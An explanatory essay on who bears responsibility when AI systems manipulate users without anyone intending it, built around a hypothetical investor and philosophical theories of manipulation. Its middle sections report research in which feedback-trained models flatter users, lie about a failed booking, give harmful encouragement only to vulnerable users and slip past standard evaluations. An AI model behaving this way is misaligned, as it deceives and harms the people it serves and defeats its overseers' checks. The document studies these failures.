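# Responsibility for harm when AI systems manipulate users without intent

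## The problem and its basic terms

An AI system can push a person toward a harmful choice even if nobody intended it to. For example, a chatbot may flatter a user into keeping a bad plan, or a recommendation algorithm may show someone videos that leave them worse off. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether to call such influence manipulation and about who should answer for the harm: the person who made the choice, the company that built the system, the company that offered it, or perhaps nobody. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) focused on manipulation "in the absence of explicit human intent" rather than on people who use AI to manipulate others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, treated unintended manipulative effects as a harm in their own right and pointed to products that developers had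 optimised for engagement, such as some AI companions.

### The case of Mara

In a hypothetical case, Mara has $40,000 in savings and is unsure whether to invest in a restaurant that a friend is opening. She describes the offer to a general-purpose AI chatbot, which a company trained partly on users' ratings of its replies. The chatbot has no access to the restaurant's accounts, but it answers that the investment is sound, that she has clearly thought it through, and that a good neighbourhood restaurant feels like a family kitchen on a Sunday. Mara invests and loses her money when the restaurant closes within a year, an outcome that nobody at the company wanted.

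The same story has three versions.

In Version A, the line about the family kitchen persuades Mara by accident. She spent her childhood Sundays in her grandmother's kitchen, but she has never mentioned this to the assistant. Most people would have skimmed past the line. The reassurance left her as undecided as before.

In version B, the reassurance sways Mara. During training, hesitant people gave higher ratings to replies that calmed them, so such replies became more common when a user sounded unsure, as Mara did. No engineer asked for this pattern or noticed it.

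In Version C, a human adviser rather than an AI says the same words to Mara, because the restaurant pays him a commission for every investor he brings in.

Version B is plausible. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on ratings from simulated users. In one set of conversations, the simulated user was unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. A user who went ahead had a good experience and could rate the later replies more highly. During training, the model began leaving out the drawbacks, and many more of the simulated users went ahead. The paper describes this setup as unrealistic, and no real person took part. The experiment is therefore good evidence that such a pattern can arise without anyone asking for it, but it provides little evidence about how often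 this happens in products.

### Why the case is hard

In version C, the adviser deliberately chose words to overcome Mara's hesitation because he wanted his commission. Some people would put a little of the blame on Mara for not checking, but everyone would blame the adviser first. Versions A and B have no adviser, but nearly everything else is the same, including the sentences Mara reads and the money she loses.

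When an AI system seems to manipulate people, there may be no human manipulator behind it. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a short philosophical essay from Cardiff University, gives the example of a hypothetical Instagram engineer who builds an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements that will interest people, measuring interest by viewing time and clicks. After some training, the algorithm shows users propaganda urging insurrection, along with advertisements for guns, because both sympathetic and horrified viewers keep watching. At least the horrified viewers seem to have been manipulated, but the engineer had no idea this would happen and was not trying to manipulate anyone.

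Mara's own part makes responsibility even harder to assign. She is an adult, she asked for the opinion, and she could have asked her friend for the accounts before paying. The developer had never heard of Mara and did not foresee this conversation. It is easy to excuse each party in turn until no person seems to meet the conditions of responsibility for the harm, although someone ought to answer for it. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

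### Manipulation, persuasion and coercion

Manipulation is a way of influencing a person's choice that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion, and people usually think it is wrong. Its exact definition is disputed, but rational persuasion and coercion are clearer concepts.

Rational persuasion works by giving someone facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), says it succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's own scrutiny. The assistant would have persuaded Mara rationally if it had gone through the restaurant's rent, its likely takings and how often new restaurants fail, and she had weighed all this and invested. It would still have been rational persuasion if she had then lost everything.

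*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes coercion as restricting someone's acceptable alternatives. If Mara's landlord owned a stake in the restaurant and threatened to evict her unless she invested, he would be coercing her. Manipulation leaves a person's options unchanged but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions", as the philosopher Joseph Raz puts it in a phrase quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). The entry's examples are mostly domestic: making someone feel guilty, nagging, charming them, exaggerating the advantages of one choice, and leading them to doubt their own judgment so that they will rely on yours.

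A definition of manipulation as any influence that is neither persuasion nor coercion is too broad. Dressing up for a job interview and showing graphic pictures of what smoking does to the lungs both influence people without giving them much of a reason, but few people would call either one manipulation.

Manipulation does not have to be hidden, though many people expect it to be. Nagging and guilt trips happen in plain view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Covert influence, as Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it, is influence that a person is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Mara can read every word of the reply, but in version B she cannot see that its confidence comes from other people's ratings.

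Some working definitions of manipulation require a purpose. Akbulut and colleagues define it as "deliberately circumventing or depreciating" a person's capacity to reason. Read strictly, that definition covers version C but not version A, and probably not version B either, unless a model can be said to act deliberately. Whether "deliberately" belongs in the definition is a question for theories of manipulation. Until that is settled, a neutral term is useful. Steering here means any influence of a system's outputs on a user's choices, whether or not it is manipulation.

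Akbulut and colleagues also separate two ways in which manipulation can do harm. Process harm lies in the influence itself, which bypasses the person's judgment, so it occurs even if the restaurant thrives. Outcome harm is what results from the influence, here the $40,000. More of one does not necessarily mean more of the other. Across nine experiments, some about financial decisions, with 10,101 participants in total, how often the tested model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour.

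### Aiming, foreseeing and causing

To intend an effect is to aim at it. The adviser in version C intends Mara to invest, and his plan fails if she keeps her money. He does not intend her to lose the money. He may foresee the loss, meaning that he expects it and carries on, but he would earn the same commission if the restaurant did well. So even in the easy version, the adviser intends to influence Mara but not to harm her.

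Mere causation is weaker than either. In version A, the company caused Mara's loss in the weak sense that she would have kept her money without its product. The friend who decided to open a restaurant also caused her loss in this sense.

Version B doesn't fit any of this neatly. Nobody aimed to get Mara to invest, but the assistant didn't reassure her by accident, since reassuring replies were common only because of the way hesitant people had responded to them. The philosopher Michael Klenk, in Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation*, holds that such influence can be non-accidental without being intentional, because it has a function.

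The law recognises several grades of fault between aiming at a harm and innocently causing one. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, applies to AI companies the four grades in the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Version B can illustrate all four if we change some facts about the company and keep Mara's conversation word for word the same. The company would act with purpose if it wanted hesitant people to part with their savings. It would act with knowledge if it were practically certain that the assistant was talking some of them into bad investments. It would be reckless if its own tests had pointed to the risk and it had released the model anyway without a good reason, because recklessness means consciously taking an unjustified risk. It would be negligent if a reasonable developer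 would have run such tests and it never did, whether or not anyone there had thought of the risk.

### The two conditions of blame

The word "responsible" has several uses. A lawyer's responsibilities to a client are duties, while a storm is responsible for a flood only in the sense that it caused the flood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes both uses from the question of whether others can properly hold a person accountable for what she did. Blameworthiness concerns this accountability, and a person is blameworthy for an act or outcome if she is a fitting target of moral blame for it.

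Philosophers usually hold that a person is morally responsible for an action only if she meets two conditions. The control condition is that she acted freely enough, which on one standard reading, given in the same entry, means that she could have done otherwise. The knowledge condition, or epistemic condition, is that she was aware of the right things when she acted. Most philosophers treat the two as separate, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* lists some who count knowledge as part of control.

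The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the knowledge condition with an example. John, who works at a fitness centre, presses a button on the wall that starts the treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. John seems blameworthy only if he was aware of what he was doing, what made it wrong, what might result and, on some views, something else he could have done. If he thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse.

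John may lose the excuse again if he threw away the instruction booklet unread or walked past a sign explaining what the button did. Most philosophers think that ignorance does not fully excuse people when it is their own fault. John's blame for the broken arm is then derivative, meaning that it comes from the earlier lapse that left him ignorant. Some philosophers add that the earlier lapse must have been a knowing one, so John is not to blame if he threw the booklet away without thinking. Others find this far too lenient. Most people would blame a babysitter who forgets about a child's allergy and serves the wrong food, even though she does not have the danger in mind at that moment.

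This matters a good deal for the developer, which plainly did not know about Mara. Philosophers disagree about how specific the awareness must be. Some require a belief that an event of the very kind that occurred might follow, so somebody at the company must have thought of users losing their savings on bad investments. Others require only a belief that someone might come to harm. Many writers ask only for reasonable foreseeability, meaning that the person could reasonably have been expected to foresee the harm, whether or not she did. A grandmother's kitchen is hard to foresee on any of these readings, but in version B somebody could at least have found a pattern in the ratings.

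Both conditions also apply to Mara. Nobody forced her, so on a simple view she had control. But if the steering bypassed her judgment, it is unclear how much control she had left. She also did not know why the assistant sounded so sure. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) adds that users may come to treat such systems as collaborators and defer to their "judgments", and that seemingly rational behaviour can lower people's guard even when they know the system lacks understanding.

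### Blame and liability

Liability is a legal duty to pay for a harm or to answer for it, and it can exist without blame. Under strict liability, the keeper of a wild animal pays for the damage it does, however careful the keeper was. Compensation sometimes requires neither blame nor an established cause. Hilbert gives the example of the American fund that compensates people for injuries from vaccines. Roughly 60% of its awards come through settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury.

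Blame can also exist without liability. If an acquaintance of Mara's knew that the restaurant was in trouble and could not be bothered to warn her, he may deserve blame but owe her nothing in law.

It is easy to confuse legal liability with moral blame in arguments about AI companies. Hilbert holds that liability does not require anyone to have intended a specific output, and that it is enough for deliberate design decisions to have made that category of output a foreseeable risk. This view is disputed, but it is about who should answer in law. A reader could accept it in full and still think that no one at the company did anything blameworthy.

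### The parties and the questions

A case like Mara's can involve four parties. The user is the person the system influences. The developer builds and trains the model and chooses what the training rewards. The deployer offers the model to users in a product and decides on the audience, the safeguards and the warnings. One company may be both developer and deployer, as in Mara's case. If the maker of a budgeting app had licensed the model and offered it to nervous savers without a warning, that maker would be the deployer. The fourth party is anyone else the user may harm. Suppose that $10,000 of the money had belonged to Mara's sister, who had trusted her to look after it. Mara would then be both the target of the steering and the person who lost someone else's savings. Her sister, who never spoke to the assistant, could reasonably complain about both Mara and the assistant. Other parties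 may also shape what a system does. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* mentions advertisers and tool providers, who may influence it through contracts, default settings or commercial incentives.

Deciding who is responsible for Mara's loss starts with asking how training produced the assistant's reply and whether the reply actually influenced her. The next questions are whether influence can be manipulation when nobody intended it, and whether a sentence that worked by luck should be classed with a learned habit of reassurance. The answers affect how responsible Mara is for her own choice. The company's responsibility has to be examined separately, because excusing Mara does not by itself make anyone else responsible. The company is responsible only if somebody there had enough control over the assistant's behaviour and either knew enough or was at fault for not knowing. If somebody did,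 a further question is whether the company would deserve less blame had the restaurant succeeded. It makes sense to divide responsibility between Mara and the company, and to ask whether a court should divide the $40,000 in the same way, only after these questions are answered.

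## How training can produce manipulation that nobody planned

In version B of Mara's case, the chatbot reassured her because hesitant users before her had rated reassuring replies higher. Four steps are enough to produce this behavior. The system gives users its outputs, and the users respond. The company's software turns their responses into a score, such as the share of thumbs-up ratings or the minutes of use. Training or testing then makes high-scoring outputs more common, and the altered system goes back to users. The process keeps outputs that score well because they are accurate, but it also keeps those that score well because of their effect on the reader, such as quieting her doubts.

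A simplified calculation shows how a small difference in user approval can greatly change the chatbot's behavior. Suppose a fifth of its replies to hesitant users are reassuring and the rest are cautious. Users approve of 60% of the reassuring replies and 50% of the cautious ones, and each round of training adjusts how common each type of reply is in proportion to its approval rate. The ratio of reassuring to cautious replies starts at 1 to 4 and grows by a factor of 1.2 each round. After ten rounds, about 61% of the replies are reassuring, and after twenty rounds about 91% are. Real training algorithms are more complicated, but they also make higher-rated replies more likely.

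In this example, the users wanted a good answer and the engineers wanted approval to rise. The program only counts approvals, so it needs no variable for a user's state of mind. Reassurance becomes more common because its effect on people raises the count, whether or not anyone has thought of that effect as a goal. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, argues that rewarding effective influence creates a strong incentive to turn from rational persuasion to manipulation. Training can produce this shift without anyone noticing the incentive.

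### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Micah Carroll and his co-authors describe four features, or axes, that a definition of AI manipulation might include.

- **Incentives.** A system has an incentive to influence people if changing their behaviour, beliefs, preferences or moods would increase the reward it receives in training.
- **Intent.** A system has intent, in the paper's special sense, if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. The authors want to separate a systematic pattern from a random output. They add that they are not claiming that the system has a mind, nor excusing its designers.
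- **Covertness.** Influence is covert to the degree that a person is unaware of how the system is attempting to change her.
- **Harm.** On one definition that they discuss, an action harms someone if she would have been better off on balance without it.

Their test for an incentive uses a causal influence diagram. This is a drawing with one point for each decision the system makes, one for each relevant fact about the world, and one for the quantity that training maximises. Arrows run from causes to effects. The system has an incentive to influence something if a path leads from its decision to its reward through that thing. In version B, the path is:

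reply → Mara's confidence → Mara's rating

Mara's confidence lies on the path, so the training setup creates an incentive to change her confidence. If accountants had rated the replies by checking them against the restaurant's books, and Mara's rating had not counted, that path would not have existed.

The diagram also shows why it matters whether training counts later rewards. Suppose a recommendation algorithm at time *x* chooses posts *a*ₓ for a user in state *s*ₓ and receives a reward *r*ₓ. If training maximises only *r*ₓ, changing the user's later state does not help the algorithm score higher. If training maximises the sum *r*ₓ + *r*ₓ₊₁ + …, there is a path from *a*ₓ through the user's later state *s*ₓ₊₁ to the later reward *r*ₓ₊₁. Posts that make the user more predictable, or more dependent on the feed, can then increase the total reward.

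The test finds incentives, but an incentive is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulative behaviour. A system may have too little data or training to exploit an incentive, and a system with random settings could produce a manipulative output by chance, though this is extremely unlikely. Many incentives to influence people are also harmless. For example, software that chooses maths exercises to improve learning needs an incentive to change students' beliefs to be useful. To find out whether a system reliably acts on an incentive, researchers could change how its outputs affect people and see whether its behaviour adapts to keep the influence. Drawing the diagram also takes judgment, because a person's beliefs are often hard to separate from her preferences.

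### Imitation of human text

Language models get their basic abilities by learning to predict text that people wrote. Some of that text is manipulative. Novels contain characters who manipulate each other, for example, and *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* points out that such passages are hard to filter out because manipulation can be subtle. A model may reproduce the manipulation when a conversation resembles one in which a person would have used it.

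When a language model learns manipulation by predicting the next word, the manipulation comes from the data. The reward for a prediction does not depend on how any reader reacts, so a diagram of the objective alone would show no incentive to influence anyone. For this reason, Carroll and his co-authors want an analysis of the whole training setup.

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), published in *Nature*, shows that models can develop both problems by imitating a warm style. The researchers instructed GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer tone while keeping the meaning and factual content exactly the same. They then trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies, without using any user ratings, and compared each model with its original version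 on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

The warm models' error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions and 4.9 on the general knowledge ones. The average increase in the results was 7.43 points, although Ibrahim and colleagues give a range of 10 to 30 in their abstract. The increase was 11 points when the user stated a false belief with the question, such as asking for the capital of France and adding that it is probably London. This is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. When the user expressed sadness without stating a false belief, the increase was 11.9 points.

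As a control, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models did about as well as the originals or better, so the extra errors probably came from the warmth rather than from retraining. The warm models mostly scored as well as before on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, and a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, sometimes had similar but weaker effects. A deployer could therefore introduce some of the problem with a few lines of instructions.

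Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and honesty may often conflict in human conversations, so a model that learns to be warm also learns to be less honest, but they didn't test this explanation. Their experiment gives good evidence of a tendency in the models, but it had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether anyone would believe the wrong answers. The questions also had clear right answers, whereas the soundness of Mara's investment was a matter of judgment.

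### Training on ratings and engagement

When users score the replies, a model can raise its reward directly by influencing the user. In their 2024 experiment, Williams and colleagues studied conversations with simulated users who were wondering whether to try smoking, as well as three other kinds of conversation. In one of those three, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. The simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error. After training, the model often told them that the booking had gone through, or tried to discourage them from taking the trip.

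In other conversations, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and rewarded it for encouraging them. The trained model encouraged them and sometimes added practical advice. In conversations about politics, it came to agree strongly with users, however extreme their views. The original model had already gone through safety training and had behaved well in almost all of these situations, but the harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of further training.

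Most people who confide in a therapist would not reward encouragement to steal, so Williams and colleagues ran the therapy conversations again with a mixed population. Most users now had a background that suggested independence. Only those whose background suggested gullibility or overdependence, as few as 2% of users, rewarded harmful encouragement. The trained model gave harmful encouragement to the vulnerable 2% and appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. Encouraging everyone would have lowered its ratings, so training favoured replies that depended on cues about who was asking. The result held even when the background did not describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

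This pattern is hard to detect from outside. Training on user feedback often left the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity unchanged, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the differences disappeared. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful replies to therapy users. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking conversations the trained model stopped lying about the booking and instead talked users out of making one, which is harder to detect.

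Williams and colleagues also had a model write out its reasoning before it replied to therapy users. In that reasoning, the model almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. The researchers warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produces its reply, so it may not be a reliable record of intent.

Because the researchers controlled the ratings and compared the same model before and after training, the experiment shows that this kind of feedback can cause targeted harmful behaviour. They got similar results with models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters. The users were simulated, however, so the experiment cannot show that any real person would have been persuaded. Williams and colleagues point to another 2024 study, by Wen and others, in which training on real evaluators' feedback led models to mislead those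 evaluators about factual and coding questions, where the stakes were lower.

Raters might reward agreement without wanting flattery. *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, a paper on the limits of training with human feedback, describes sycophancy as helpfulness taken to an extreme, because a reply seems more helpful if it assumes the user is right.

The same loop can run on engagement instead of ratings. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* gives the example of a recommendation algorithm that nudges people into a long video series, which they keep watching because they have already put in so much time. Platforms have had to push angry posts and clickbait down their rankings. Their algorithms may have learned to promote whatever provokes people, but such material could also spread because users post it and others want to see it. Some platforms have considered training on long-term measures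 instead, partly to reduce clickbait. By the logic of the diagram, this could create an incentive for slower influence that is harder to detect.

There is less evidence about engagement with chatbots. In *Characterizing the spiral*, a paper on delusions associated with AI, Moore and colleagues found that conversations tended to continue for longer when a chatbot endorsed a user's delusions. The endorsement may have kept people talking, but people with stronger delusions may also talk for longer and give a chatbot more to endorse. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on companion chatbots, separates risks that researchers have observed from those they have inferred from commercial incentives, and treats the inferred ones as hypotheses.

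### Testing variants on users

A product can also come to influence users without any change to the model. In an A/B test, a company shows different versions of a product to different groups of users, compares the versions on a measure of success, and keeps the one that does best. Software can run such tests continuously.

Suppose the maker of a budgeting app writes twenty labels for the button under each reply, including "I'm ready" and "Check the figures first", and lets software keep whichever label brings the most users back the next day. If "I'm ready" wins because it makes hesitant people feel decisive, the app will push them towards deciding, even though the maker may have had no opinion about which label was best. Designers usually craft deceptive interfaces by hand, such as subscriptions that are easy to start and hard to cancel, but a test like this could produce one that no designer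 had thought of.

Choosing between whole models can work the same way. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* describes the company's cycle of training, retraining and adjusting as an outer loop. Each model may maximise only a short-term score. But if the company keeps the versions that earn the most over a year, its choices may favour long-term influence that no single round of training rewarded.

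The best-documented real case involved both training on ratings and an A/B test. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes these effects as unintended and explains how the company thinks they arose.

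The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal, alongside changes that made better use of memory and fresher data. Each change looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the user ratings probably amplified the shift, because they sometimes favour agreeable replies.

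Before the release, OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and their patterns of use. The company's automated evaluations also looked good, but none of those it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their doubts against the positive results from users and released the model, a decision it later called wrong. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

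OpenAI's earlier statement about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. A post on the company's forum, also titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), reproduces OpenAI's admission that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

This episode involved a product with real users, unlike the simulation, but it is weaker evidence about causes. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and its account includes no experiment that removed the user ratings while keeping everything else the same. People also made the final decision to release the model, so the process was not fully automated. The account includes no information on how many users acted on a flattering reply, or what they would have done otherwise.

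### What flattering replies do to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study in *Science*, measured how often models flatter people and how the flattery affects them. The researchers gave 11 widely used models 11,587 prompts in which people described things they had done or were considering. On average, the models endorsed the person's action 49% more often than humans did. The prompts included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models still sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The forum's judgments reflect its members' norms, but the finding held up when the researchers used judgments from paid online workers instead.

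The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of these disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers had set up one version of the chatbot to be about as sycophantic as leading commercial products and another not to be.

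| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying how human the reply sounded | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, varying whether the reply supposedly came from a human or an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

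The percentages compare average ratings after a sycophantic reply with those after a critical one. The effects were smallest in the live chat, which is closest to ordinary use. On a seven-point scale, the gap there was about one point for participants' belief that they were in the right and half a point for their willingness to make amends. Participants also rated the sycophantic replies as better and said they were more likely to return to the same source. If participants behave the same way in ordinary use, a company that trains on ratings or return visits will reward the replies that make people less willing to apologise.

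The study assigned replies at random, so there is good evidence that the replies caused the differences between the groups. It had no neutral condition, because the researchers found that people often read supposedly neutral replies as approval. It compared endorsement with criticism instead, so some of the gap may come from criticism making people more apologetic. All the participants were in the United States, and the study mainly measured what they said they would do rather than what they later did.

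### Whether people notice

The participants do not seem to have recognised the flattery. Cheng and colleagues report that participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", even when the models merely echoed their views. In the experiment that varied the supposed source, participants who thought an AI had written the reply trusted it less and rated it lower than those who thought a person had, but the reply affected their judgment of the dispute just as much. So telling people that they are talking to an AI, a common form of disclosure, may do little to protect them from this kind of influence. The experiment did not test a more specific warning, such as one that the model tends to agree with whoever is asking.

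Flattery is hard to spot partly because each user sees only her own conversation. *When the market asks no price*, a paper on the psychological effects of chatbots, reports that models affirmed both sides in 48% of moral conflicts on ELEPHANT, a set of tests for social sycophancy. Someone who read both conversations would notice the contradiction at once, but each person would see only a reply that agreed with her.

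Researchers can't rely only on asking people whether they noticed any manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* warns that people may misunderstand how a system works and that the question itself may prompt them to say yes. Researchers could instead measure how well people understand a system, for example by asking them to predict its behaviour. But if the system's own developers don't fully understand it, this standard is very hard for anyone else to meet.

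### From an average to one person

Even a well-run experiment may not show whether a reply changed a particular person's decision. Cheng and colleagues also looked at messages participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. About 75% apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one. Suppose 100 people read the sycophantic reply and 50 of them neither apologise nor admit fault. The results from the other group suggest that about 25 of the 100 would have done neither after a critical reply as well. If the sycophantic reply never made anyone more apologetic, it made the difference for the other 25, but the data don't show which of the 50 they were.

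Evidence about a model's outputs is even less informative about one person, since manipulative cues did not reliably predict people's reactions in Google DeepMind's experiments. A developer could therefore show that its chatbot reassures hesitant investors too often without showing that it influenced Mara. To learn that, someone would have to look at her circumstances, such as whether she had already told her friend she would invest, or whether she had been about to ask for the accounts when the chatbot told her the investment was sound.

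In version B, an experiment on hesitant investors could at least show how often reassurance sways people like her. In version A, the line about the family kitchen might sway one reader in many thousands, which is too small an effect to detect in an average.

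## Whether manipulation requires an intention

Even if an experiment showed beyond doubt that the assistant's reassurance led Mara to invest in version B, someone could still deny that she was manipulated, because manipulation might require a manipulator who intends something.

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why intention seems to matter. Jones is riding to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that passengers can't avoid bumping into one another. He deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the car just as the door closes. An accidental bump would have made the rival equally late, but he would have had much less to complain about. Chatbots can't avoid influencing people either, since every reply has some tone and any tone may sway somebody. If version B is like an accidental bump, Mara has had bad luck and nobody has manipulated her. The comparison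 isn't exact, though, because reassuring replies became common because of their effect on people. Philosophers disagree about how much intention manipulation requires and what the manipulator has to intend.

### Leading someone astray on purpose

The most demanding accounts require the manipulator to try to make the other person go wrong. Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that there are ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions, and that manipulating someone means trying to make her beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion falls short if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention can also fall short, when someone dwells on a detail that hardly matters to her choice. This is known as the trickery account, and its best example is Shakespeare's Iago, who plants a handkerchief so that Othello will wrongly believe his wife is unfaithful.

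For Noggle, the relevant ideals are the ones the manipulator himself accepts, which makes manipulation similar to lying. Someone who repeats a falsehood he believes isn't lying. Similarly, an adviser who sincerely thought the restaurant was a safe bet and Mara's fears were excessive would not manipulate her by calming them, even if he was wrong about both. Other philosophers, such as Jason Hanna, require the resulting belief or emotion to be actually faulty, whatever the influencer thinks of it.

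In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk offers several counterexamples to the trickery account. In one, a terrible cook tells his wife that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he made. He seems to manipulate her without trying to give her a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. In another, a politician who doesn't care about the environment learns that her voters do, and wins their votes by giving good arguments for protecting it. The voters' beliefs are sound, but Klenk still counts her as a manipulator. Readers who think she is merely insincere will find this case less convincing than the first.

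Noggle's 2025 account tries to cover cases of pressure like Carola's. It treats manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, such as a faulty belief or emotion, or akrasia, which is acting against one's own better judgment. Someone who gives in to nagging although she thinks she should hold out is akratic in this sense. But pressure probably does not always work this way. Carola may reasonably judge that a bad lunch is worth accepting to keep Mark from hurting himself, in which case she has not acted against her better judgment.

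Massimo Renzo also requires an intention. In his view, a manipulator intentionally interferes with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that they either fail to do what they have reason to do or do it for the wrong reason. Suppose the restaurant had been an excellent investment and the adviser in version C had persuaded Mara by playing on memories of her grandmother. She would have made a good choice for the wrong reason, and Renzo could still say that the adviser manipulated her.

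Renzo also denies that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. Iago needs Othello to think about the handkerchief and draw a conclusion, and Renzo finds this objectionable because it uses Othello's own agency against him. The account's weak point is the word "reasons", which could mean the facts that bear on a person's choice or only her beliefs about those facts, and could concern morality or her own interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that accounts of this kind are hard to evaluate until someone settles which reasons count.

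### Wanting an effect without caring how

Many people who seem manipulative care little how they get what they want, but have no plan to lead anyone astray. Marcia Baron therefore sets a weaker requirement for intent than Noggle or Renzo. On her account, a manipulator aims to get another person to do what he wants and is reckless about how he does it. He need not be aware of this aim. A salesman who says whatever might close the deal would qualify, whether or not he hoped to give the customer a false belief.

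She describes manipulativeness as a vice of excess in how, and how much, a person tries to influence others. The opposite vice is failing to speak up when one should, for instance by letting a drunk guest drive home. But people can go too far in influencing others without manipulating them. Someone who keeps giving good arguments to a person who has asked him to stop is overbearing, even though he uses only rational persuasion. So the idea of excess explains what might be wrong with a manipulator's character better than it distinguishes manipulation from other influence.

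Kate Manne illustrates an unconscious aim with the example of Joan, who thinks some of her relatives neglect her and responds by giving them lavish presents. The gifts seem to be an attempt to make them feel guilty, but Joan does not consciously intend this. Manne also suggests that people can behave manipulatively even while consciously intending not to.

Someone who thinks manipulation requires a conscious intention can deny that Joan manipulates her relatives, but must also explain away other familiar cases. Young children sometimes seem manipulative before they can form complicated intentions, and some adults seem manipulative out of habit. We might blame a child less, or not at all, but it would be odd to conclude that the child was incapable of manipulation.

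Joan resembles the assistant in version B because her gifts serve a purpose she would not recognise. But that purpose is Joan's own, whereas nobody at the company has an unconscious wish for Mara to invest. Manne's view would therefore cover version B only if the assistant itself had something like an unconscious aim.

### Indifference to reasons

Michael Klenk's indifference account defines manipulators by something they fail to care about. His *(Online) Manipulation* gives an earlier version of the account, which defines manipulation as careless influence. The manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and he disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons she may have for doing so. He doesn't need to want those reasons hidden from her, but he would have used the same method even if it had revealed none.

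A picture or a display of emotion can reveal reasons without an argument, if it helps someone recognise what counts for or against a choice and act on that. The influencer does not have to care about the other person's goals. In Klenk's example, a marketer who doesn't care about the goals of passers-by can put up a poster that explains the real benefits of a new medicine without manipulating anyone.

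Klenk compares manipulation with bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. A liar tries to make people believe something false, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. Klenk's politician has a similar attitude to reasons, since she would have used flattery if it had worked better than good arguments. Her arguments reveal reasons to the voters, but that is not ultimately why she chose them, so on this account she manipulates the voters.

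In these papers, a manipulator still intends to influence people. By 2024, in Cardiff University's series, Klenk had replaced the intention with a function so that the account could cover technology. A website that makes subscriptions hard to cancel has the function of locking users in, because that effect explains the design, even if no particular person intended it. Jessica Pepp and her co-authors propose a related "tendency condition", which requires a behaviour to occur partly because it tends to influence people in that way. Klenk's main example is YouTube's "watch next" algorithm, which selects videos to achieve a goal without checking whether they give the viewer any reason to watch them.

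Version B fits this account well. Training favoured reassurance because hesitant users approved of it, and would have done so whether or not the replies revealed anything about the investments. The assistant had not seen the restaurant's accounts, so its confidence could have revealed little about the business.

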